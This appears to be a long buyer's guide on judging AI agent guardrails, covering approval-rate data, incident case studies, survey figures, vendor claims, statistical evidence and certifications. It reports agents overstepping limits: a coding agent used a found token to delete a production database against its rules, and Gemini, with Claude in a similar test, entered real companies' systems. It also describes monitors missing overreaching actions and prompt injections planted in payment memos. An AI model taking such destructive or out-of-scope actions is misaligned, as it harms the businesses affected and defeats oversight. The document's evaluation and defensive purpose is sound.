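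Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve. Users do object when they have something substantial to read, so the high approval rate for prompts may not mean that nearly all the requests were safe. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, which is common when approval prompts appear too often.

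Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code and showed each of them one dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Using both would have blocked little more than auto mode alone, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The testers were working in a test environment, though, and might have taken more care with their own files.

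The closest thing to a measure of harm in live use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review and a model then graded. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic does not report what share of sessions in each mode was flagged. If, for example, the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% of all auto mode sessions compared with 0.063% of all manual sessions.

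Anthropic reads too much into one customer's figures. About 10% of sessions at Gusto included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". A count of refusals can't show that, because it doesn't separate correct refusals from wrong ones. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal even if the agent never tries anything dangerous.

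Despite its favourable results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Comparable figures from OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work inside a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or refuses such actions in place of the user. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

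Trębacz and colleagues also report that, in a sample from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. If Codex users approve requests as readily as Claude Code users do, this figure shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests users would approve, but it is weak evidence that the approved actions were safe.

OpenAI's miss rates come from synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreaching actions and 0.7% of prompt injections. The 0.7% figure covers only three kinds of attack. When the researchers added others, such as destructive deletions, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, but they considered most of the additional misses minor.

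These results can't be used to rank the two products because the percentages have different bases. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls, while OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's refusals are 0.07% of everything Codex does, and a company could lower that figure by enlarging the sandbox without improving its decisions. The researchers also point out that Auto-review doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox.

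Meta has a much larger record, but of a different kind of work. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the company's automatic reviewer, Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, examined more than 535,000 code changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. These caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate for changes that people had reviewed. The system's name suggests that it kept the easy changes and left the risky ones to people. If so, its incident rate would be much lower even if both reviewed equally well.

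None of these figures comes from a bank, a hospital or an independent guardrail vendor. Mistakes are also easier to reverse in coding, since version control lets a developer undo most bad edits, while a bank often can't recall a payment. A bank should therefore ask a vendor for the same measurements from customers whose agents move money: the share of harmless live actions that the product blocked, the share of real bad actions that it missed, and the number of cases used to calculate each share.

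### The PocketOS database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests, when it found that its credentials did not match. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, without asking first.

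That volume held the production data and the recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call, and the disruption lasted 30 hours. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*.

The missing control was a confirmation step at Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's complaint that one call could erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. PocketOS also had no recent backup outside that volume.

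Two controls failed. Notebookcheck reports that the agent had been given written safety rules and later stated that it had broken them. Such rules are instructions to the model, not a supervisory guardrail. The access token should also have limited what the agent could reach, but the agent found one that allowed far more than PocketOS had realised, including changes to production from a staging task.

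The evidence for why the agent acted is weaker than the evidence for what it did. The Verge warns that part of the story comes from the chatbot itself. When a model explains an earlier action, it writes new text that may not match what led to the action. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a public incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. Crane put more weight on the systems around the model.

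### The Gemini test

In May 2026 the security firm Irregular was testing Google's Gemini on cybersecurity tasks. The target was a fictional company, but the model entered protected systems at three real ones. Google confirmed this in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular explained that the fictional company's name overlapped with a real internet domain and that some test environments had internet access by mistake.

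The boundary around the test should have confined the model to simulated systems, but it failed because someone had misconfigured it. In Xinhua's report, neither Google's statement nor Irregular's explanation mentions a separate check that each target belonged to the exercise before the model acted on it.

Another safeguard worked, but only after Gemini had gained access. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. The restraint came from the model itself, not an outside component. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular told Google only at the end of July. Google argued that the events needed no public disclosure because Gemini's safety mechanisms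 had stopped it, which is a generous reading given how late it stopped.

### "Our product would have stopped it"

A guardrail vendor could make this claim about either incident. The claim is about what would have happened under conditions that never existed, and it is much easier to make once everyone knows which action caused the damage.

At PocketOS, a rule that holds every volume deletion for a person's approval would have worked only if the deletion had passed through the enforcement point. The agent was using a token it had found, so a gateway in front of its official tools might never have received the call. If it had, the reviewer would have seen a request from an agent working on a staging task to delete a volume, with a plausible reason attached. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests they see, so the reviewer might have approved this one too.

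A list of permitted targets might not have stopped Gemini from hacking a real company. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that one of the real companies shared its name with the fictional target. If Irregular had put the fictional company's domain on the list, that would have repeated the mistake in the guardrail, and the list could have permitted the real company too. Because hacking was the assignment, the testers could not have run the test with a guard model that looks for hacking unless they first lowered its sensitivity.

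Anthropic's first post on auto mode contains claims of this type. It lists actions from the company's incident log that auto mode would block. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials, much as happened at PocketOS. The list describes what Anthropic designed the judge to do. The same judge missed about nine of the 52 real overreaching actions, so it is far from certain to catch any particular one.

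The August post has better evidence because it describes actual blocks. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of Anthropic's computing system, and auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. But the post's three examples are successes that the vendor picked, so they don't show how many other actions got through.

To support a claim about a past incident, a vendor would have to replay it:

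- The replay starts from the recorded trajectory, with the permissions and data that the agent had on the day.
- The product runs in a version and with settings that a customer would plausibly have had before the incident. A rule written afterwards to catch that exact action proves nothing.
- The agent keeps working after a block, as in any closed-loop test.
- The vendor repeats the replay many times, because models do not behave identically on each run.
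- The same settings also run on ordinary tasks, to show how much legitimate work they would have stopped.

The replay also has to use the same agent. Qazinform reports that in a similar test, Anthropic's Claude continued after recognising that it had reached real companies, so a replay with Claude might end differently from one with Gemini.

A vendor that knows an incident only from the press can't run such a replay, because it has neither the agent's trajectory nor its permissions. It can build a similar case and test its product on that, which gives useful evidence about similar cases. A buyer should first confirm that the incident happened. The next section covers this check along with the others.

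Two case reports also can't show how common such incidents are. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving AI agents in the past year. The Paypers notes that the survey had 418 respondents, that the vendor Token Security commissioned it, and that 61% of the organisations with incidents had suffered data exposure. That is about 40% of the whole sample. The answers are self-reported, and a data exposure could be anything from one misdirected file to a serious leak.

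### How many companies run agents

Vendors often begin by citing how many companies already use agents, but the published figures for mid-2025 differ by a factor of four. *AI, Risk, and the Road Ahead* (2025), from Team8, an investment firm that backs security companies, reports that nearly 70% of enterprises have agents in production. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* gives 17%.

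Much of the gap may come from whether the surveys counted planned deployments. Rebholz (2025), who read Team8's full report, describes the figure in *CISO's Top 2025 Concern* as 67% who "will deploy agents in 2025", with another 23% to follow in 2026. The 67% would then include companies that had not yet started. The unsigned summary *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)* reports that 42% of Gartner's respondents planned to deploy agents within 12 months. Adding them to the 17% gives 59%, which is not far from Team8's figure.

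Definitions of an AI agent also differ, and the wording can greatly change survey results. Orchid Security's article in The Hacker News (2026) cites Team8's figure with a very broad definition, "any system that can answer and act". A second survey from Gartner (2025) questioned 360 managers of business software in the same two months as the survey behind the 17%. Three-quarters were piloting, deploying or had deployed "some form of AI agents", but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones.

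The samples also differ. Team8 surveyed just over 110 security leaders at what it calls some of the world's most influential enterprises. Gartner (2025) says it surveyed 2,501 chief information officers (CIOs) and technology executives from all regions, company sizes and sectors, including public bodies. Large companies with senior security staff probably adopt agents earlier than most. Chance alone can't explain the difference in results, since a random sample of 110 would usually land within about nine percentage points of the true share.

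Both numbers are now out of date. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations have deployed agents. IT-Online's *'Volume is not value' when it comes to AI* (2026) gives the sample as 2,002 CIOs and technology executives.

| Survey | When | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team8 | Published July 2025 | Over 110 | In production, or due for deployment in 2025 | Nearly 70% |
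| Gartner, CIOs | May–June 2025 | 2,501 | Agents deployed | 17% |
| Gartner, software managers | May–June 2025 | 360 | Some form of agent, including pilots | 75% |
| Gartner, software managers | May–June 2025 | 360 | Fully autonomous agents, including plans under consideration | 15% |
| Gartner, CIOs | May–July 2026 | 2,002 | Agents deployed | 37% |

Gartner's two CIO surveys also suggest that companies deploy agents more slowly than they plan to. In 2025, 17% had agents and another 42% expected to have them within a year. A year later, 37% had them, an increase of about 20 points instead of the expected 42, although the two surveys may not have asked the same people. In the newer survey, another 34% plan to deploy agents within 12 months. If the same proportion of them follow through as last time, about 53% will have agents in mid-2027, instead of 71%.

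### Guardian agents in use, and the forecasts

Companies that run agents may not use a separate product to supervise them. Gartner's February 2026 Market Guide, as quoted by The Hacker News, describes deployments of guardian agents as "mainly prototypes or pilots", although advanced organisations already use early versions. This helps explain why so few deployment records are available. The summary of the guide puts guardian agents at less than 1% of current spending on AI agents.

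Gartner's forecasts are much more ambitious. According to the summary, Gartner expects that:

- by 2028, organisations will spend 5 to 7% of their budget for AI agents on guardian agents;
- by 2029, independent guardian agents will remove the need for about half of the security systems that now protect agents, in more than 70% of organisations;
- by 2030, guardian agents will make up at least 6% of the market for AI agents, or more than $3 billion a year.

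These predictions come from Gartner, which named this market and advises clients on it. In June 2025 it predicted that guardian agents would have at least 10 to 15% of the AI agent market by 2030, but eight months later it lowered the minimum to 6%. The $3 billion figure appears to rest on a forecast by another research firm, MarketsandMarkets. Gartner's summary cites that firm's estimate that the whole AI agent market will reach $52.62 billion in 2030, and 6% of that is about $3.2 billion. If the whole market grows more slowly than forecast, the figure for guardian agents would also be lower.

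Forecasts also change as vendors repeat them. The summary puts the yearly growth of the whole AI agent market at 46.3%. AgilePoint, a vendor, applies a 46% rate to guardian agents alone on its download page for Litan and Plummer's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026). The two rates can't both be right, because spending on guardian agents would have to grow considerably faster than the total to rise from under 1% of it to 6%.

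Silverfort's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, a vendor's page, quotes another Gartner forecast, that through 2028 at least 80% of unauthorised agent transactions will come from internal breaches of company policy, such as oversharing or misguided agent behaviour, rather than from attacks. Nobody can check that percentage yet, but the PocketOS deletion and the Gemini test both happened without an attacker. A bank that tested a product only with planted instructions would learn little about how it handles an agent that takes unauthorised actions while trying to finish its assigned task.

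## How to check claims about what a product can do

Deployment records for guardrails are scarce, so a bank that wants to buy one has to rely largely on vendors' claims. Many of these claims can't be tested because vendors don't specify what the product does, in which cases, or how often. The bank can get these details by sending the vendor a few written questions before it spends anything on testing.

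### From a marketing sentence to a testable claim

Suppose a vendor says its guardrail "stops unauthorised payments with 99% accuracy". Six questions would turn this into a claim that a test could prove wrong:

- Which action? The product may hold a payment, or only flag it after the money has gone.
- Which cases? A figure from obvious scams says little about invoices from real suppliers with new account numbers.
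- Which error? Accuracy mixes missed frauds with wrongly blocked payments.
- At what threshold? The vendor may have measured recall at a sensitive setting and false alarms at a lenient one.
- Measured by whom? Whoever ran the test may also have chosen the cases and written the labels.
- On which version? The figure may belong to last year's product, or to a test with a different agent.

If the vendor answers these questions, its claim might become: "Version 4.2, on its default settings, holds at least 99% of fraudulent supplier payments and at most 1% of legitimate ones, measured by the bank on its own past cases." The bank could test this on those cases and find that the product holds only 90% of the frauds. A vendor that can't answer the questions may still have a good product, but its 99% figure isn't evidence of that. Amazon's "up to 99%" for its reasoning checks has this problem because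 it is unclear which error the figure counts.

### "Industry's first", "deterministic" and "in production"

In an announcement timed for a June 2026 conference, LangGuard calls its product Arbiter "the industry's first proactive agent action enforcement engine". A buyer can check the word "first" by looking for an earlier product that does the same thing. AWS's policy service was generally available in March 2026. Operant AI (2026) launched Agent ScopeGuard that same month, which it says blocks out-of-scope actions before they run. LangGuard's claim holds only if "proactive" has a narrower meaning, which the company doesn't give. A bank doesn't need to spend long on this check, because a product can be first and still miss most bad payments.

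LangGuard also calls Arbiter's outcome deterministic, and lists three possible verdicts: allow, block or escalate. "Deterministic" should mean that the same call, with the same history and rules, always gets the same verdict. A fixed list of verdicts doesn't guarantee this, because a model judge can choose from such a list and still give the same call different verdicts. The bank can test for consistency by replaying recorded calls many times, including some borderline ones, and checking whether the verdicts differ. A product could pass this test and still be wrong every time. Arbiter also generates policies for its customers, so the bank should check whether the same written requirement produces the same policy twice.

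Help Net Security's *Trustwise secures AI deployments from security risks* describes Harmony AI, a guardrail from the vendor Trustwise, as "live in production with top financial and healthcare enterprises" and, in the same sentence, as in private preview for selected customers and partners. Both can be true if a few early customers run it on real traffic. The bank needs to know how many there are, how long they have used the product, which actions it checks, and whether it can block them or only records them. If the customers don't want to be named publicly, Trustwise could arrange a private call with one. Trustwise would pick a satisfied customer, so the bank should also ask to speak to one that stopped using the product.

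Trustwise claims "90-100% runtime alignment" with companies' policies, but an agent that breaks policy in 5% of its actions is already 95% aligned without a guardrail. Trustwise also says that Harmony AI detects 40% more hallucinations and policy violations than "baseline systems". That could mean it caught 14 of 100 violations where the baseline caught 10, or 98 where the baseline caught 70. Neither of Trustwise's figures includes false alarms.

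### Hypothetical incidents with exact losses

Vendors also make claims by telling stories. Operant's March announcement has a section headed "Real-World Scenarios". In one, a digital bank's payments agent follows an instruction hidden in the memo of an incoming transfer, and six customers lose more than $240,000. In another, an insurer's agent cancels coverage for a family whose home has burned down, and the family spends more than $18,000 before anyone reverses the mistake. In a third, a hospital's agent postpones an appointment for a patient who is recovering badly from surgery.

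Operant introduces the stories as scenarios that illustrate what is at stake and begins each heading with "If", so it doesn't claim outright that they happened. But the text under the headings is in the past tense and gives exact losses, with no company, date or source. Anyone who copies one of these paragraphs into a board paper without its heading presents the scenario as a real event.

LangGuard's announcement opens with a similar paragraph, about an unnamed company whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds. The details match the PocketOS deletion, so that incident did happen. The style of a story therefore doesn't show whether it is true, and neither does an exact sum, because $240,000 is as easy to invent as "a large loss". A buyer needs evidence from outside the vendor's own text, such as a named victim, a court filing or an entry in an incident database.

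Operant's stories are also weak arguments for the product. In the hospital and insurance cases, the agent read data it wasn't authorised to see, which ordinary access control should have prevented. The payments case does need a guardrail, because making transfers was the agent's job. Operant says ScopeGuard would have flagged the transfers once they deviated from the agent's "defined operational parameters", but doesn't specify which parameter they violated. A bank could check this claim by planting an instruction in a transfer memo on a test system, letting the agent read it and watching what ScopeGuard does.

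Operant also promises "zero disruption to intended function", and explains that ScopeGuard interrupts only unauthorised actions. If everything outside the configured scope counts as unauthorised, no block can count as a disruption. The bank should instead compare how many harmless tasks its agent finishes with and without the product.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a vendor tests a guardrail on 300 bad payments and it catches them all. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the guardrail misses a share *p* of bad payments, the chance that it catches all *n* in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as long as the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

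(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A guardrail with a miss rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

| Bad actions tested, with none missed | Miss rate the test supports | Recall the vendor could claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Under 10% | 90% |
| 300 | Under 1% | 99% |
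| 3,000 | Under 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | Under 0.01% | 99.99% |

For a claim about misses, only bad actions count toward *n*. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a bank would have to process 30 million payments to see the 30,000 bad ones needed to confirm 99.99% recall. Hardly any customer could do that from live use, so a vendor that advertises this figure should be able to show results from a very large test.

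With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so 300 trials support only a claim of "under 1.6%". To support a claim of "under 1%" again after fixing the fault, the vendor needs new cases, because it has adjusted the product to the original 300.

Related cases count for less than their number suggests. Suppose somebody wrote 30 fraud stories and had a language model produce ten versions of each, with different names and amounts. If the guardrail always treats the ten versions of a story alike, the 300 cases contain only 30 independent trials, and a clean result supports "under 10%". A common approximation for the cases in between is:

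effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of versions per story and *ρ* measures how closely their outcomes agree, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 cases provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones, which raises the bound to 5.5%. A buyer should therefore ask how many separate stories a test set started from. Because *ρ* can't be estimated from a test with no failures, counting stories instead of versions is the cautious choice.

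The bound also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. A criminal who finds one wording that gets through will keep using it, and the miss rate for those payments may be close to 100%.

### Claims that regulators challenged

None of the companies in the following cases sold a supervisory guardrail, but they made the same kinds of claim.

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General announced in a press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), that an investigation found the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The word "found" is too strong, because the case ended in a voluntary agreement that resolved the allegations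 without a court ruling on whether the figure was false.

The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces paid no penalty, denies wrongdoing and stands by its advertised rate of under 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries. The company points out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital patients. Without one, the rate is harder to rely on, because it depends on which errors Pieces counts as severe. By the rule of three, supporting the rate would also require checking about 300,000 independent summaries and finding no severe errors.

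The agreement lasts five years, although Texas can end it sooner at the company's request. It requires Pieces to explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it. Pieces must also tell customers the product's purpose, its known risks and limitations, and the types of data and models used to train it.

Workado sold a detector of AI-written text that it advertised as 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers would check. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They measured the 98.3% accuracy on academic text, but Workado promoted the detector mainly for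 marketing copy and other plain writing. On non-academic text, the best accuracy the students measured was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written items.

Regulators' press releases need checking too. When the FTC announced the case, it called the 53% an accuracy rate and compared the product to a coin toss, but the complaint gives 53.2% as the recall. If both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would clear half. Workado's customers would still have gotten far worse results than it claimed.

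Workado settled, so these remain allegations. The FTC then approved a final order that bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice about the proposed order, says the evidence must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" but gives no minimum sample size. The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note, says standards for such evidence are still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The order binds only Workado, but a bank could put similar terms in its contract with a guardrail vendor.

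The most relevant case of 2026 concerns Air AI, which sold conversational AI to entrepreneurs and small businesses. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes it as a case about how agents are marketed and about claims that they can replace staff. According to Everything-PR, a trade site, the FTC alleged that Air AI made false statements about earnings, refunds and product performance. Air AI settled in March 2026. Mealey's *FTC, AirAI Entities Reach Agreement Over Misrepresentation Claims* (2026) reports that the company will end its deceptive claims about growth and earnings and stop promising refunds. CFO Dive reports an $18 million judgment, of which the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the full amount.

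The settlement didn't establish whether Air AI's agents worked as advertised, and the reported terms include no evidence standard like the one for Workado. Everything-PR also notes that the largest judgments in the FTC's recent AI cases involved earnings promises, not claims about accuracy. The case therefore shows that the FTC will pursue a company that sells agents, but it offers little evidence of how the FTC would treat an inflated recall figure.

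Business customers have some protection. In May 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with Cox Media Group. Gordon and Lawrence (2026) explain in *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims* that the company wanted customers to believe it was responsible for the adverts people see for things they have just talked about. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the proposed orders prohibit misrepresentations about the features of Cox's marketing services, and concludes that the FTC will act when deceptive AI claims harm businesses as well as consumers.

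Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a "dual approach" at the FTC, which has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about their capabilities. This enforcement can come late. Workado's accuracy claims stayed on its website until June 2024, and the complaint that accompanied the final order is dated August 2025. By then, a bank that bought a guardrail because of such a claim could have been using it for years.

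### What certificates, listings and insurance examine

Vendors often answer questions about effectiveness with a document from somebody else. Each kind of document examines something different:

| Document | What somebody examined | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy | Whether the guardrail recognises a bad payment |
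| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI, including responsibilities and risk assessments | The error rates of its products |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent's safeguards and its behaviour under test | How much a guardrail contributed |
| Gartner Market Guide listing | Whether the vendor is a representative example of the market | How well the product works |
| Red-team report | The attacks that one team tried on one version | Other attacks, and usually false alarms |
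| Insurance policy | The price at which an insurer will accept a defined risk | Losses outside the policy's terms |

A SOC 2 report is still worth reading, because a guardrail vendor may store a bank's messages and account numbers. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises customers to ask which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was. For example, a report on the vendor's older monitoring product may not cover the gateway that now holds the bank's payments.

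ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system. Trustwise says one of its components aligns AI behaviour with 17 standards, including ISO 42001. This is the company's description of its own software, not a certificate from an outside auditor.

AIUC-1 comes closest to a test of behaviour. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the startup behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, planned to have independent auditors try to make an agent fail, leak data or act dangerously. Safer agents could get better insurance terms. But a payment agent that passes with a guardrail running might have passed without it, so the audit shows the guardrail's effect only if the auditors test the agent with and without it. Rune Kvist, the startup's chief executive, compares its role to that of the independent bodies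 that crash-test cars, but the comparison is imperfect because the company helped write the standard and also plans to offer the insurance. It has good reason to be strict if it has to pay for the agents' mistakes, but less reason if other insurers carry the losses.

Gartner's Market Guides list vendors without rating them, so a listing is not evidence of how well a product performs. Operant, for example, advertises that it is the only vendor listed in six of Gartner's AI security reports.

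A red-team report is useful if it lists the attacks tried, the product version, the settings and the time spent. A vendor's summary such as "no bypass in 300 attempts" doesn't show that the bypass rate is below about 1%. The rule of three would give that bound only if the attempts were independent, and attackers build each attempt on the last. A different team might also succeed on its first day.

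The price of an insurance policy gives some information. If a policy costs $20,000 a year and the insurer expects to make money, it expects to pay out less than that per year on average. That could mean that the guardrail works well, that the policy excludes most of the likely losses, such as payments that an employee approved, or that the agent handles little money. The bank should read the exclusions and find out who would receive the payout, since a policy that protects the vendor may not reimburse a customer.

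### The allegations against Delve

Even the right kind of document is useless if nobody did the work it describes. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that on 18 March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a compliance automation startup that reached a $300 million valuation, of generating fraudulent audit reports. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, identifies the writer as a former client.

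Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* gives more detail, although its publisher also sells compliance services. By its account, a leaked spreadsheet linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Allegedly, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used identical templates, and the auditors' conclusions were in place before clients had submitted any evidence. The templates prove little, because reports against the same standard naturally share wording. Reaching conclusions before seeing the evidence would be much more serious, but the leaked reports were drafts, so it matters whether anyone changed them later.

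Delve's executives called the material "a mix of fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university. They also said they were removing substandard audit firms from their network and offering customers free new audits and penetration tests. Co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. By early April, the startup accelerator Y Combinator had parted ways with Delve. The allegations were still in dispute in those spring accounts, and neither Kaushik's admission nor the split with Y Combinator proves fraud.

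A bank that receives a SOC 2 report from a guardrail vendor can ask the audit firm directly whether it issued the report. It can also ask when the auditors received the evidence and which samples they examined. Mondaq suggests being curious about a report that records no incidents across dozens of organisations. A report deserves the same curiosity if its description of the vendor's systems would fit any other company.

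### An acceptance test on the bank's own work

The bank can learn more from its own cases than from any of these documents. It should collect past frauds and near misses, and ask its fraud team to write new cases that differ in more than names and amounts. It also needs harmless cases that look suspicious, such as an honest supplier changing banks. Two people should label each case independently and record where they disagree. The vendor shouldn't see any of the cases, and the bank should set some aside for later tests.

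The bank and the vendor then agree on the pass marks in writing, before either has seen a result. If the rule is no misses in 300 bad cases, a pass supports a miss rate under 1%, but a guardrail that misses only one bad action in 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. If the rule is at most two misses in 630 bad cases, a pass supports the same claim, and the same guardrail would fail only about 3% of the time. Few banks have 630 unrelated frauds to draw on. With 60, even a perfect result supports only a miss rate under 5%, and the bank should record that figure instead of the vendor's 99%.

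Following ADMITBench's approach, the agreement should also list any misses that would make the product fail regardless of the total. It should specify the test settings and who decides disputed labels, so that nobody can relabel a miss afterward.

The next step is a shadow period, in which the guardrail records its verdicts on live work but blocks nothing. Suppose the bank's agents take 40,000 actions over 20 working days. The guardrail would have blocked 200 of them, and reviewers judge that 12 of those were bad. The other 188 were false alarms, about 0.5% of all actions, and only 6% of the alarms were correct. Reviewing ten alarms a day at three minutes each would take half an hour, which the bank may find acceptable.

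The bank learns much less about misses from the shadow period. If it examines 300 of the 39,800 unflagged actions at random and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of all the unflagged actions, or about 400, could still be bad, so the bank also needs the hidden cases. Before going live, it should also run a closed-loop test on a copy of its payment system, with and without the guardrail.

A pass applies only to the versions the bank tested. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates, including changes to any model inside the guardrail, and let the bank keep the old version until it has retested. The bank also has to retest when it changes its own rules, tools or agent. It should rerun the old cases and add some it held back, because the vendor may have learned from the first test. It should compare results on individual cases as well as total scores. If an update catches five frauds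 that the old version missed but misses five that the old version caught, recall stays the same, but somebody should look at the five new misses before the update goes live.

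## How to check claims about where a product comes from

A guardrail can pass every one of the bank's tests and still cause trouble because of its origin. The vendor may not own the software it sells, or the licence of a model inside the product may not allow the bank's use. Claims about origin are of five kinds, and each needs a different record:

| Claim | Why a bank should care | Record to check | What the record leaves open |
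|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Who is liable when it fails | Company register | Whether that company wrote the software |
| Which institution it came from | Who owns the technology, and on what terms the vendor uses it | The institution's own pages | How much of the product came from there |
| When somebody first built or used it | How much experience lies behind it | Dated archives, code history, a customer's records | Whether the early version resembles today's |
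| What is patented | Whether the vendor or a rival could restrict its use | Patent databases | Applications that the patent office has not published |
| Which models and code it rests on | Licence terms, supply-chain risk, and errors shared with the agent | Licences, model cards, bills of materials | Anything the vendor left out |

### The company and the institution

The bank first needs the vendor's legal name, which may differ from the product's name. The coding tool Cursor, for example, is made by a company called Anysphere. With the legal name, the bank can check a company register to see when the company was formed and whether it still exists. Britain's register also lists directors, but the free search in Delaware, where many US startups register, shows neither directors nor owners.

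The Integrity Protocol's site describes its founder's career but names neither him nor a company. Meridian Verity, which offers a gate for AI actions, also names no company or people on its main page. Either could still be honest, since a lone developer may not have formed a company yet. But the bank needs a named person or company to sign a contract with, and a lone developer may be unable to pay for a $48,000 mistake.

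An institution's name on a vendor's site can mean anything from a licence to a directory entry, so the bank should check what the institution itself says. SRI, a research institute in California, confirms on its site that Zerker Labs is a new SRI spinout and that SRI has licensed its OLIVE platform to the company. SRI has an interest in Zerker's success, but it knows what it has licensed, so its statement is strong evidence of origin.

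OLIVE's record is no evidence that Zerker's first product, Treeship, is reliable. SRI developed OLIVE partly with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and defence, intelligence and police users have run it in production. But OLIVE transcribes speech, identifies speakers and detects synthetic recordings, while Treeship issues a cryptographic receipt for each action an agent takes. SRI doesn't state that Treeship contains any OLIVE code. Treeship is open source, so the bank's engineers can inspect its code themselves.

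The evidence linking Refractal to MIT is much weaker. MIT CSAIL's *Refractal*, an entry on a site of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, appears under "Startup Connect". It describes a product that monitors AI systems and enforces policies for government, defence and regulated organisations. It doesn't mention the founders, any MIT research, a licence or an investment, so it confirms only that the laboratory lists the company. Refractal may have closer ties to MIT, but this entry isn't enough evidence to call it "developed at MIT". The bank could ask MIT's licensing office whether the company holds a licence.

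### Dates

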